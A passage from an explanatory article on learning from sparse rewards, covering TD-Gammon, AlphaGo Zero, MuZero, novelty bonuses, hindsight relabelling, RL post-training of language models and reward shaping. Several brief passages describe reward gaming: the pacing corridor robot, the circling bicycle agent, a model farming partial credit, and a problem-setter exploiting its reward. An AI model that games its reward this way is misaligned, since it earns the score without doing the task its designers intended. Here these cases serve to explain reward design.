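| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

All the values approach 1, which is correct because every game ends in a win. But A doesn't change until the fifth game and reaches 0.5 only in the ninth.

The values become useful when the learner has a choice of moves. Suppose D also has a move that leads to a lost position, worth 0. After three games, the learner can compare 0 with 0.875 and pick the better move without playing to the end. The reward is still as sparse as before, but the change in the learner's own prediction now gives it a signal after every move.

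A simpler method, called Monte Carlo, moves every value towards the result once the game ends. With the same step size, all five positions would be at 0.5 after one game. That is much faster in this example, but real games contain mistakes. If a program plays well up to E and then blunders, Monte Carlo moves the value of A towards a loss, just as it does the value of E. The temporal-difference rule changes the value of A only if the value of B has changed. Its drawback is that it learns from predictions that are wrong at first.

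TD(λ) is a compromise between the two. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each surprise also goes to earlier positions. With λ = 0.5, the first win would raise E by 0.5, D by 0.25, C by 0.125 and so on back to A.

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro applied TD(λ) to backgammon in a program called TD-Gammon, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook's chapter *Applications and Case Studies*. The reward was zero except on a win, so the value of a position was the probability of winning from it, which a small neural network estimated. The program played both sides. For each roll of the dice, it evaluated the 20 or so positions it could reach, moved to the one with the highest value and then updated the network.

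The network started with random weights, so the first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After a few dozen games, the program improved rapidly. After about 300,000, it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves and used features he had designed for backgammon.

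Tesauro then gave those features to TD-Gammon as extra inputs and kept the self-play and the reward. This version was clearly better than every previous program. Human knowledge still helped by describing the position, but the network learned how much weight to give each feature. Version 3.0, after 1.5 million games, won 6 points over 20 games against the expert Kazaros. Strong players also changed some of their openings to match the program's.

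The later versions also looked two or three turns ahead when choosing a move, which made them play better but did not change the learning rule.

### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned partly from its own look-ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position s and outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

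1. **The program searches.** Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position along the way, a simulation picks the move with the highest sum of Q and U. Q is the average of the predictions v from earlier simulations that took this move. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried:

$$U(s,a) = k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

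N is the number of times simulations have taken a move, and k is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the search includes the new v in the average for every move on the path.

2. **The program moves.** The visit counts give a second set of move probabilities, **π**. Early in the game, the program draws its move at random according to **π**. Later it takes the most visited move.

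3. **The game ends.** The rules determine the winner. For each position, z is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

4. **The network learns.** The program stores s, **π** and z for every position, and training changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so it trains the network to give each move the same probability as the search did. The third is regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

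Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds that the second move leads to better positions and visits the moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network predicts v = 0.2 and the player goes on to win, so the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if **p** matched **π**. Training therefore raises the probability the network gives the second move in similar positions.

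It would do so even if the player had lost, because **π** doesn't depend on z. A plain policy gradient, by contrast, makes all the moves of a lost game less likely, including the good ones. The search evaluates each move separately by comparing it with the alternatives in the same position.

The search can do this only because v carries information about results. At the start of training, v is close to random, but a simulation that reaches the end of a game gets the real result from the rules. So v should become reliable first for positions near the end and then for earlier ones, much as the value spread from E to A. The search then finds better moves, games between better players make v more accurate, and a more accurate v makes the next search stronger.

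### How many lessons one game contains

A game of 200 moves gives the network 400 targets, because each position is paired with the game's result and a set of search probabilities. The result is the same for every position, except that its sign flips depending on whose turn it is. The search probabilities differ from position to position and cover up to 362 moves (361 points on the board and a pass). So although the reward has only two possible values, the training signal is very detailed, and most of the detail comes from the search.

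Searching before each move takes a lot of computation. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game takes 320,000 simulations to produce one result. But the search lets the network learn from a much stronger player than itself. In a tournament on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the trained network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

### Scale and results

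The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. The program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm but had started from human games and kept some hand-designed features.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

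After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. It received no reward for captures, so it could give up the habit as soon as other moves won more often. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn. A reward for handling ladders would probably have taught them sooner, but Go players would have had to know in advance that ladders mattered.

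AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with z = 0 for a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game and then played 100-game matches:

| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
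| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times are misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train the networks. Each network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions.

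AlphaZero still started with the exact rules, which its search used to work out what each move would lead to and when a game was over. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2020, learned to search without them. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move changes that list, and a third computes **p** and v from the list. The search runs entirely on these predicted lists. In training, MuZero starts from a stored position, predicts the effect of each of the next few moves that were actually played, and adjusts all three parts so that **p** and v match the stored search probabilities and the final result at each step. In video games, it also learns to predict the rewards along the way. The lists aren't trained to reproduce the board, so they need to contain only what helps with these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly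 surpassed it in Go. It still needed the real game to supply the results it learned from.

### How today's chess engines learn

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Its network can play well without search, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), but in self-play a search guided by the network still chooses every move. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that generating these games takes by far the most computation in training, and avoids this step by training new networks on games Leela had already played. Training on games from two different network designs produced almost equally strong networks, which suggests that the quality of the search matters more than the network inside it.

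Stockfish, which its developers say consistently wins engine championships, no longer relies on the hand-written evaluation it used against AlphaZero. Version 14 learned to evaluate positions from billions that Leela had scored and billions that Stockfish had scored itself, according to the Stockfish 14 announcement. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore them all, according to the Stockfish 19 announcement.

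Stockfish's network gets a separate score for every position, which is about as dense as a training signal can be. But those scores come from a network that learned from the results of its own games. Once one program has slowly learned to estimate the value of positions from results, another can learn from those values directly.

### What a win-only reward leaves out

A reward for winning is the same whether the win is narrow or crushing, quick or slow. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, point out that AlphaZero-style programs often make "slack" moves when victory is assured. To a human, these moves look clearly inferior, but they usually don't change the reward. Occasionally, they cause the program to lose its advantage and change the outcome of the game.

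Perfect values would make this harmless, because a move that threw away the win would have a lower value, but learned values are only approximate. When ten moves all seem 99% likely to win, small errors determine which one the program picks, and it can keep choosing moves that preserve the win without making progress.

Schmidt and colleagues compared different rewards in a game played on a board of 3 squares by 9, with one chess king on each side. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite end. In one position, one move wins in 11 turns, another wins in 15, and all the others lose. A win-only reward gives both winning moves the same value, +1. The researchers trained agents with each reward, declared a draw after 180 turns, and tested them against a perfect player. The agents with the win-only reward were slow to unlearn moves that led to the turn limit. Even at the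 end of training, they didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions.

Agents with a bonus for faster wins soon played perfectly. This comparison is a little unfair, because Schmidt and colleagues used the same bonus formula to grade all the agents. The games that reached the limit are stronger evidence, because drawing from a winning position is a failure even if only the result matters.

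A designer who adds such a bonus has to choose its size. Suppose a loss gives a reward of −1 and a win gives 1 plus 0.05 for each point of the margin. The program would then prefer an 80% chance of winning by 20 points to a 95% chance of winning by 1. KataGo, a strong Go program with several additional training targets, rewards larger wins according to a curve that its developer tuned by hand. Schmidt and colleagues instead suggest ranking each outcome against recent games. A win better than 90% of recent outcomes gets 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, regardless of how many turns or points separate it from the others. In the small king game, this also led to fast wins, after a slower start.

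### Learning from results without search

Two recent programs show that search can be left out of training. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which both players secretly arrange 40 pieces and must guess the opponent's. Ataraxos learned through self-play and a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

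One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same results. The arranging network learns directly from the final result, as in Monte Carlo methods, while the moving network learns from a blend of results and predictions, as in TD(λ). Sokota and colleagues discard most of each game's moves and train only on those that changed the expected result a lot, for better or worse. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster, and the program also learned more from each game.

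Ataraxos searches only when it plays a match. In a simplified version of Stratego, its network won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players without search. The whole system used 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 to train. DeepNash, an earlier DeepMind program that didn't reach the level of the best humans, used about 5.5 billion games and cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million. So training with the same kind of sparse reward can be cheap or very expensive, depending on the learning algorithm.

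Both the result and a penalty for straying too far from random moves shape Ataraxos's policy during training. The penalty is strong at first and weaker later. Without such a penalty, a program in a game with hidden information can cycle through strategies, each beating the last one but losing to an older one.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players build up armies on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its practice games averaged about 730 turns. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, by contrast, used dense, hand-designed rewards.

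Straka and colleagues also trained some agents with a shaped reward. After 24 hours, these agents led those with the win-only reward by an average of 150 Elo points. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90, and the best win-only agent was stronger than two of the four shaped agents. The final agent trained on about ten times as much data as these test runs, and Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further at that scale. That would fit Sutton's claim that hand-built help matters less as computation grows, but they didn't continue the comparison long enough to see whether it happens.

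### The conditions behind the success

All these programs had a fast simulator with exact rules. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would take about 5,000 years if played one at a time, at an hour each. The Generals.io simulator can compute more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues hope for practical uses only on problems where people can build fast and accurate simulators.

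Designers also limited the length of games, because programs play randomly early in training and their games can go on for a very long time. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after at most 722 moves, and AlphaZero's chess games counted as draws if they went on too long. These limits can affect what a program learns. Online Stratego declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but Ataraxos became stronger when its training games used a limit of 100. Sokota and colleagues think the shorter limit may have discouraged dawdling, which Schmidt and colleagues discouraged by changing the reward instead.

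Self-play may be the most important condition. A beginner who plays only against a master loses nearly every game and so learns very little from the results. Two copies of the same program each win about half of the games that have a winner, at any skill level. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games get harder at the right pace without anyone having to design a curriculum. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes self-play programs as teaching themselves which examples to learn from.

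The balance exists because one side's win is the other's loss. In another form of self-play, one program invents problems and another solves them, and the balance can then fail. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently clever problem-setter can find strategies that earn it a high reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

Even in a two-player game, playing an equal opponent doesn't help a program learn if neither side ever wins. In Generals.io, a player has to capture the opponent's base, which is at least 17 steps away on a full-size map. Random players almost never manage this, and Straka and colleagues found that training on such maps from the start didn't work. They therefore kept the same reward but began with bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, and increased the distance each time the agent could win at least 60% of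 its games against a random player.

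## When does a reward for success alone teach nothing?

A random guess at the 20-digit binary lock has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right. A learner rewarded only for the whole code therefore needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward. If each digit is scored separately, the learner can work out the code from one attempt by keeping the digits that scored 1 and flipping those that scored 0. A 30-digit lock would take about a billion attempts with the sparse reward, but still only one with the dense reward.

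Self-play programs avoid such long waits by playing opponents of their own strength, but a lock offers no easy wins of this kind.

### Why a policy stays the same until it succeeds

A policy gradient weights each attempt by its reward, so a batch in which every attempt earns 0 leaves the policy unchanged. Subtracting the average reward makes no difference, since it is also 0. A value function that starts at zero doesn't help either, because it already predicts the 0 that each attempt earns, which leaves no error to pass back to earlier states.

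In batches of eight, a learner guessing at the lock would go through about 131,000 batches on average before its first update. That update can make a large difference. If it raises the probability of each correct digit from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of entering the whole code rises from about 1 in a million to 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. At 0.7 per digit, the chance is about 1 in 1,250. A reward curve that is still at zero therefore doesn't show whether the learner is one success away from rapid progress or will never succeed in any practical amount of time.

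*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt at the task. A different policy gradient method wouldn't have helped. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem with no correct attempts contributes nothing under four such methods, including one that gives extra weight to hard problems.

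Rare successes are much better than none, but they make updates lopsided. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the other seven push the policy away from what it just did. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, reduced the weight of failures while successes were rare. On a task of diagnosing faults in 5G networks, their model reached a final reward of 0.84, compared with 0.72 when failures had full weight and 0.71 when they had none. The failures therefore contained useful information.

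### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, the best-known example of this problem was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a level of 24 rooms, collects keys, opens doors and avoids deadly obstacles. Even with perfect play, some rewards are hundreds of steps apart. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play many Atari games well from the screen and the score, scored 0 on this one in 2015.

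Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The game is therefore easier to start than the 20-digit lock. Later programs reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, but then got stuck because the next rewards required long sequences of correct moves.

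| Method | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 |
| Bonus for rarely seen screens | 2016 | 3,700 |
| Policy gradient without a bonus | 2018 | 2,497 |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | over 43,000 |
| Average human | – | 4,753 |

Some programs also did well by learning from human demonstrations, but Burda and colleagues point out that those programs benefited from a version of the game that always responds to the same moves in the same way. The version Burda's team used sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so a program couldn't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

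### Rewarding novelty

A novelty bonus gives the learner something to pursue before it finds the real reward. At each step, the learner receives the game's reward plus a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state. In a small task, the program can count its visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count rises. This doesn't work directly on Atari screens, because a screen rarely repeats exactly.

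Random network distillation estimates familiarity with two neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers, f(x). The other network learns to predict that list from the screens the program has visited. The bonus is the prediction error:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for screens like those the second network has trained on and large for new ones. The list of numbers has no meaning in the game. It only has to be something the second network can learn to predict for familiar screens.

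If the network had to predict the next screen instead, anything random would produce a permanent bonus. Burda and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which such a learner sits in front of a television showing static because it can never predict the next image. When they tried this kind of bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program similarly went back and forth between two rooms, because the random repeats made it impossible to predict exactly when it would cross the boundary. It averaged only 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because f(x) depends only on the current screen.

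With this bonus, the best program often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In one run of a longer experiment, the program visited all 24 and completed the level once. Programs that received only the bonus, not the score, still found more than half the rooms, and one found 21.

The bonus worked less well when success required a long-term plan. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last two doors lie on the way out. To save keys for them, the program has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening those would earn points immediately. It rarely saved the keys. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, the program found no positive reward, while the average human scores 6,464.

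A novelty bonus can distract from the goal because it is an added reward. Once the program had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because the program seldom survived long enough to reach them. But the bonus fades as states become familiar, and it requires no knowledge of how to play the game.

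### Relabelling failures

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right but has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot.

The learner receives the goal as part of its input. After an attempt, the program stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with the state the learner actually reached as the goal. It recomputes the rewards for the second copy, so that copy contains a success. Training on both copies teaches the learner how to reach many different states, and it can apply this knowledge to goals it hasn't yet achieved.

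Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a row of binary digits. Each attempt began with a random row and a random target, and each action flipped one digit. The reward was −1 until the row matched the target. A standard learner could solve the task with up to 13 digits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling.

Relabelling wouldn't open the 20-digit lock, although the task looks like digit-flipping. In the digit-flipping task, the learner can see the target and has to learn how to reach it. The lock's digits are easy to set, but the code is secret, so relabelling would teach the learner to enter any code on request without helping it find the right one.

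Many robot tasks resemble the digit-flipping task, since the designer knows where the object should go. In simulation, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Without relabelling, a novelty bonus helped only with sliding, and only a little. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after training with small errors in the box's position. Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling.

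For the lifting task, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues initially couldn't train the policy without this, but they later found that putting some of the targets on the table was enough.

### Returning to promising states

Starting partway through a task is also the main idea of Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019. A program that explores from the beginning of every game has to repeat a long, dangerous route before it can try anything new. With a novelty bonus, it may also stop returning to a promising area before it has explored what lies beyond.

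Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the route it took to each. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it by restoring the saved state of the game, and explores from there with random moves. If it finds a new situation, or a better route to an old one, it adds this to the archive. In a second stage, it trains a policy on the best routes it found, with randomness added to the game so that the policy doesn't depend on repeating exact moves.

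On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any knowledge specific to the game, and more than 650,000 with some hand-coded knowledge, such as the player's position and room. With such knowledge, it also averaged almost 60,000 points in *Pitfall!*, where earlier programs without demonstrations had scored nothing.

On the version of the lock where one wrong digit leads to a dead end, a learner that could restore saved states and tell dead ends from open paths would need only a couple of tries per digit. On the ordinary sparse lock, every partial code looks equally promising, so returning to one is no better than starting again. Go-Explore therefore needs intermediate states that differ in some useful way, even if none of them earns a reward.

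### How much of the answer is already in the model

A pretrained language model can solve many problems at least occasionally, so a reward for correct answers has something to reinforce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define this head start precisely. Let π be a reference that writes good responses *y* to a prompt *x*, and let π̂ be the pretrained model. The coverage profile is

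$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the reference's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the reference is. A low value means good coverage. Suppose half of the prompts are algebra problems, where the model writes the reference's solutions a tenth as often as the reference does, and half are geometry problems, where it writes them a millionth as often. For N = 1,000, the profile is 0.5. A thousand tries per problem would be enough for the algebra but not for the geometry.

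Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for "best-of-N", which draws N responses from a model and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". Their coverage principle is the finding that training a model to predict the next token also improves its coverage, although coverage is not the training objective. Average prediction error can be a poor measure of coverage. In one of their experiments, the error kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

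If reinforcement learning depends on what the model already does, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, pass@k for one problem is

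$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 shows roughly what a model can do at all.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The trained models had become more reliable on problems they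 could already solve, but no longer solved some that they had previously solved occasionally.

Lucky guesses explain little of the original model's success on hard problems. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. For 24 of the 25 problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution. They also tested a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a form of distillation. It solved more problems than its original model at every number of attempts, so the model's size didn't cause the limit.

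### Evidence that training can go further

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. *KARL* (2026) reports such a change for agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the original models in the earlier study often needed many more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

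*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's starting point. When researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on a set of school mathematics problems. When they first trained the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites the ProRL study, in which long training enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model had failed despite many attempts.

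In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue of the earlier study) give the clearest explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. For problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128 on harder problems. Training on problems that were much too hard brought no such gain.

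In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a second kind of story problem. At 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer skills to these problems. At 1%, the transfer worked, even though the pretraining examples were all very simple. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on which component skills the model already has. A model may be able to learn a new combination of familiar steps from a sparse reward, but only if it produces that combination at least once.

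Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many attempts a simplified type of language model needs when it must find the whole answer by chance. If the model already gives the correct response with probability α, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A reward that checks each token as the model writes it reduces this to linear growth with length.

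### One problem with two rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested both the reward and the starting point on a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But this counts the pair (0, 0) twice, so the answer is 117.

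The researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters in three versions. They left one unmodified, trained one towards the correct answer and trained one away from it. Each version then went through reinforcement learning with a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a larger language model judged whether the solution reached five milestones:

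- setting up a valid method, such as factoring (0.05)
- finding the relations between x and y (0.05)
- applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly (0.10)
- counting the pairs for at least one factor (0.15)
- subtracting the pair counted twice (0.25)

A solution could earn up to 0.6 this way. The wrong answer 118 also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. Later milestones were worth more, so that the model wouldn't learn to reach only the easy ones. Solutions lost points for repeating themselves or for leaving out a final answer in the required format.

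These are the pass rates over 128 attempts:

| Starting model | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made a large difference for the unmodified model. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from sparse rewards, and that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model to do something it almost never does.

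The bottom row shows a case where dense reward was not enough. The model trained away from the answer learned to raise its reward to about 0.6, the most it could earn without answering 117, but it never gave that answer. Partial credit can lead a model towards an answer, but training can't reinforce the answer until the model produces it.

The researchers saw the same pattern in a second task, where they trained models to produce a particular film quote. The dense reward gave credit for text that came close to the quote. One model's success rate rose from 0.5% to 10% with the sparse reward and to 49% with the dense one. A larger model that never produced the quote in 10,000 attempts before training stayed at 0% with either reward. In both tasks, the dense reward worked only for models that were occasionally right before training.

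The AIME result is also less general than the jump to 92.2% suggests. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem, so they didn't measure whether it became better at mathematics. The judge had the five steps of the solution, which wouldn't be available for an unsolved problem. And a pass rate of 3.9% still provides some signal, since about a quarter of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. In the film-quote task, another model went from 3.5% to 99.9% with the sparse reward alone. More training with the sparse reward might also have raised the pass rate on the AIME problem.

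### Problems on which every attempt fails

Developers often have many problems that their model never solves, which leaves it no successes to learn from. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a common training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems. They then collected harder problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times in a row.

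Failing a problem 128 times in a row doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will do so about half the time. When Qu and colleagues tested the original model on the hard problems again, it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on only these problems raised this to 32.9%, so the sparse reward still taught the model a good deal.

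Attempts to make the model explore more were disappointing. A bonus for choosing less predictable tokens made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts didn't help either, because the model still had to succeed once to earn the reward. Adding an equal number of easier problems reduced the result on the hard ones from 32.9% to 23.8%, because the model improved on problems where it was already earning rewards and this hurt its performance on the rest.

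The method that worked resembles Go-Explore. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a human-written solution, just long enough for it to succeed at least once when it continued from there. They trained the model on the problems both with and without these openings, and still rewarded it for a correct final answer. The model then solved 42.5% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, without any help. When trained to imitate the full human solutions instead, it solved 12.4%.

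Giving the model the opening of a solution is useful only if the model can later solve the problem without it. Qu and colleagues think the model learns to do this because it often goes back over earlier steps, so it also practises reasoning that starts closer to the original problem. When they told the model not to repeat anything from the opening, it did better with the opening and worse without it.

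*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, putting them in formats that were easier to answer. Training the model on its successes with the rewritten problems also improved its results on the originals.

Both methods require someone to supply a solution or an answer. Even then, the opening of a solution may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to continue. For such problems, Qu and colleagues expect that developers may have to train the model directly on material derived from the solutions.

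## What do intermediate rewards add, and what do they change?

An intermediate reward gives a learner a signal to learn from before its first success. It also counts towards the total reward that the learner maximises, so a behaviour other than success can earn the most reward.

### The corridor and the bicycle

A robot starts at position 0 of a corridor. The goal is at position 4, where the robot earns 10 points and the attempt ends. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the goal. Steps back lose no points, and later points count as much as earlier ones.

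A robot that walks straight to the goal earns 4 points for its steps and 10 for arriving, or 14 in total. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back earns 1 point every two steps. It has 15 points after 30 steps, and its total keeps growing as long as it doesn't arrive.

A time limit doesn't stop the pacing. If attempts stop after 100 steps, the best plan is to pace for 96 steps and then walk to the goal, which earns 62 points. A discount helps only if it is strong enough. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth about 10.7 points and pacing forever about 5.3, but with γ = 0.99, walking is worth only 13.6 and pacing about 50.

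In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading back.

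About 20 years later, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a program to ride a similar simulated bicycle to its target without any shaping. How much a learner needs intermediate rewards therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

### Rewarding changes in a potential

In the corridor, the designer could solve the problem by charging 1 point for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this solution. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

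$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's average return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If an attempt never ends, the discount shrinks the last term towards zero, with the same result.

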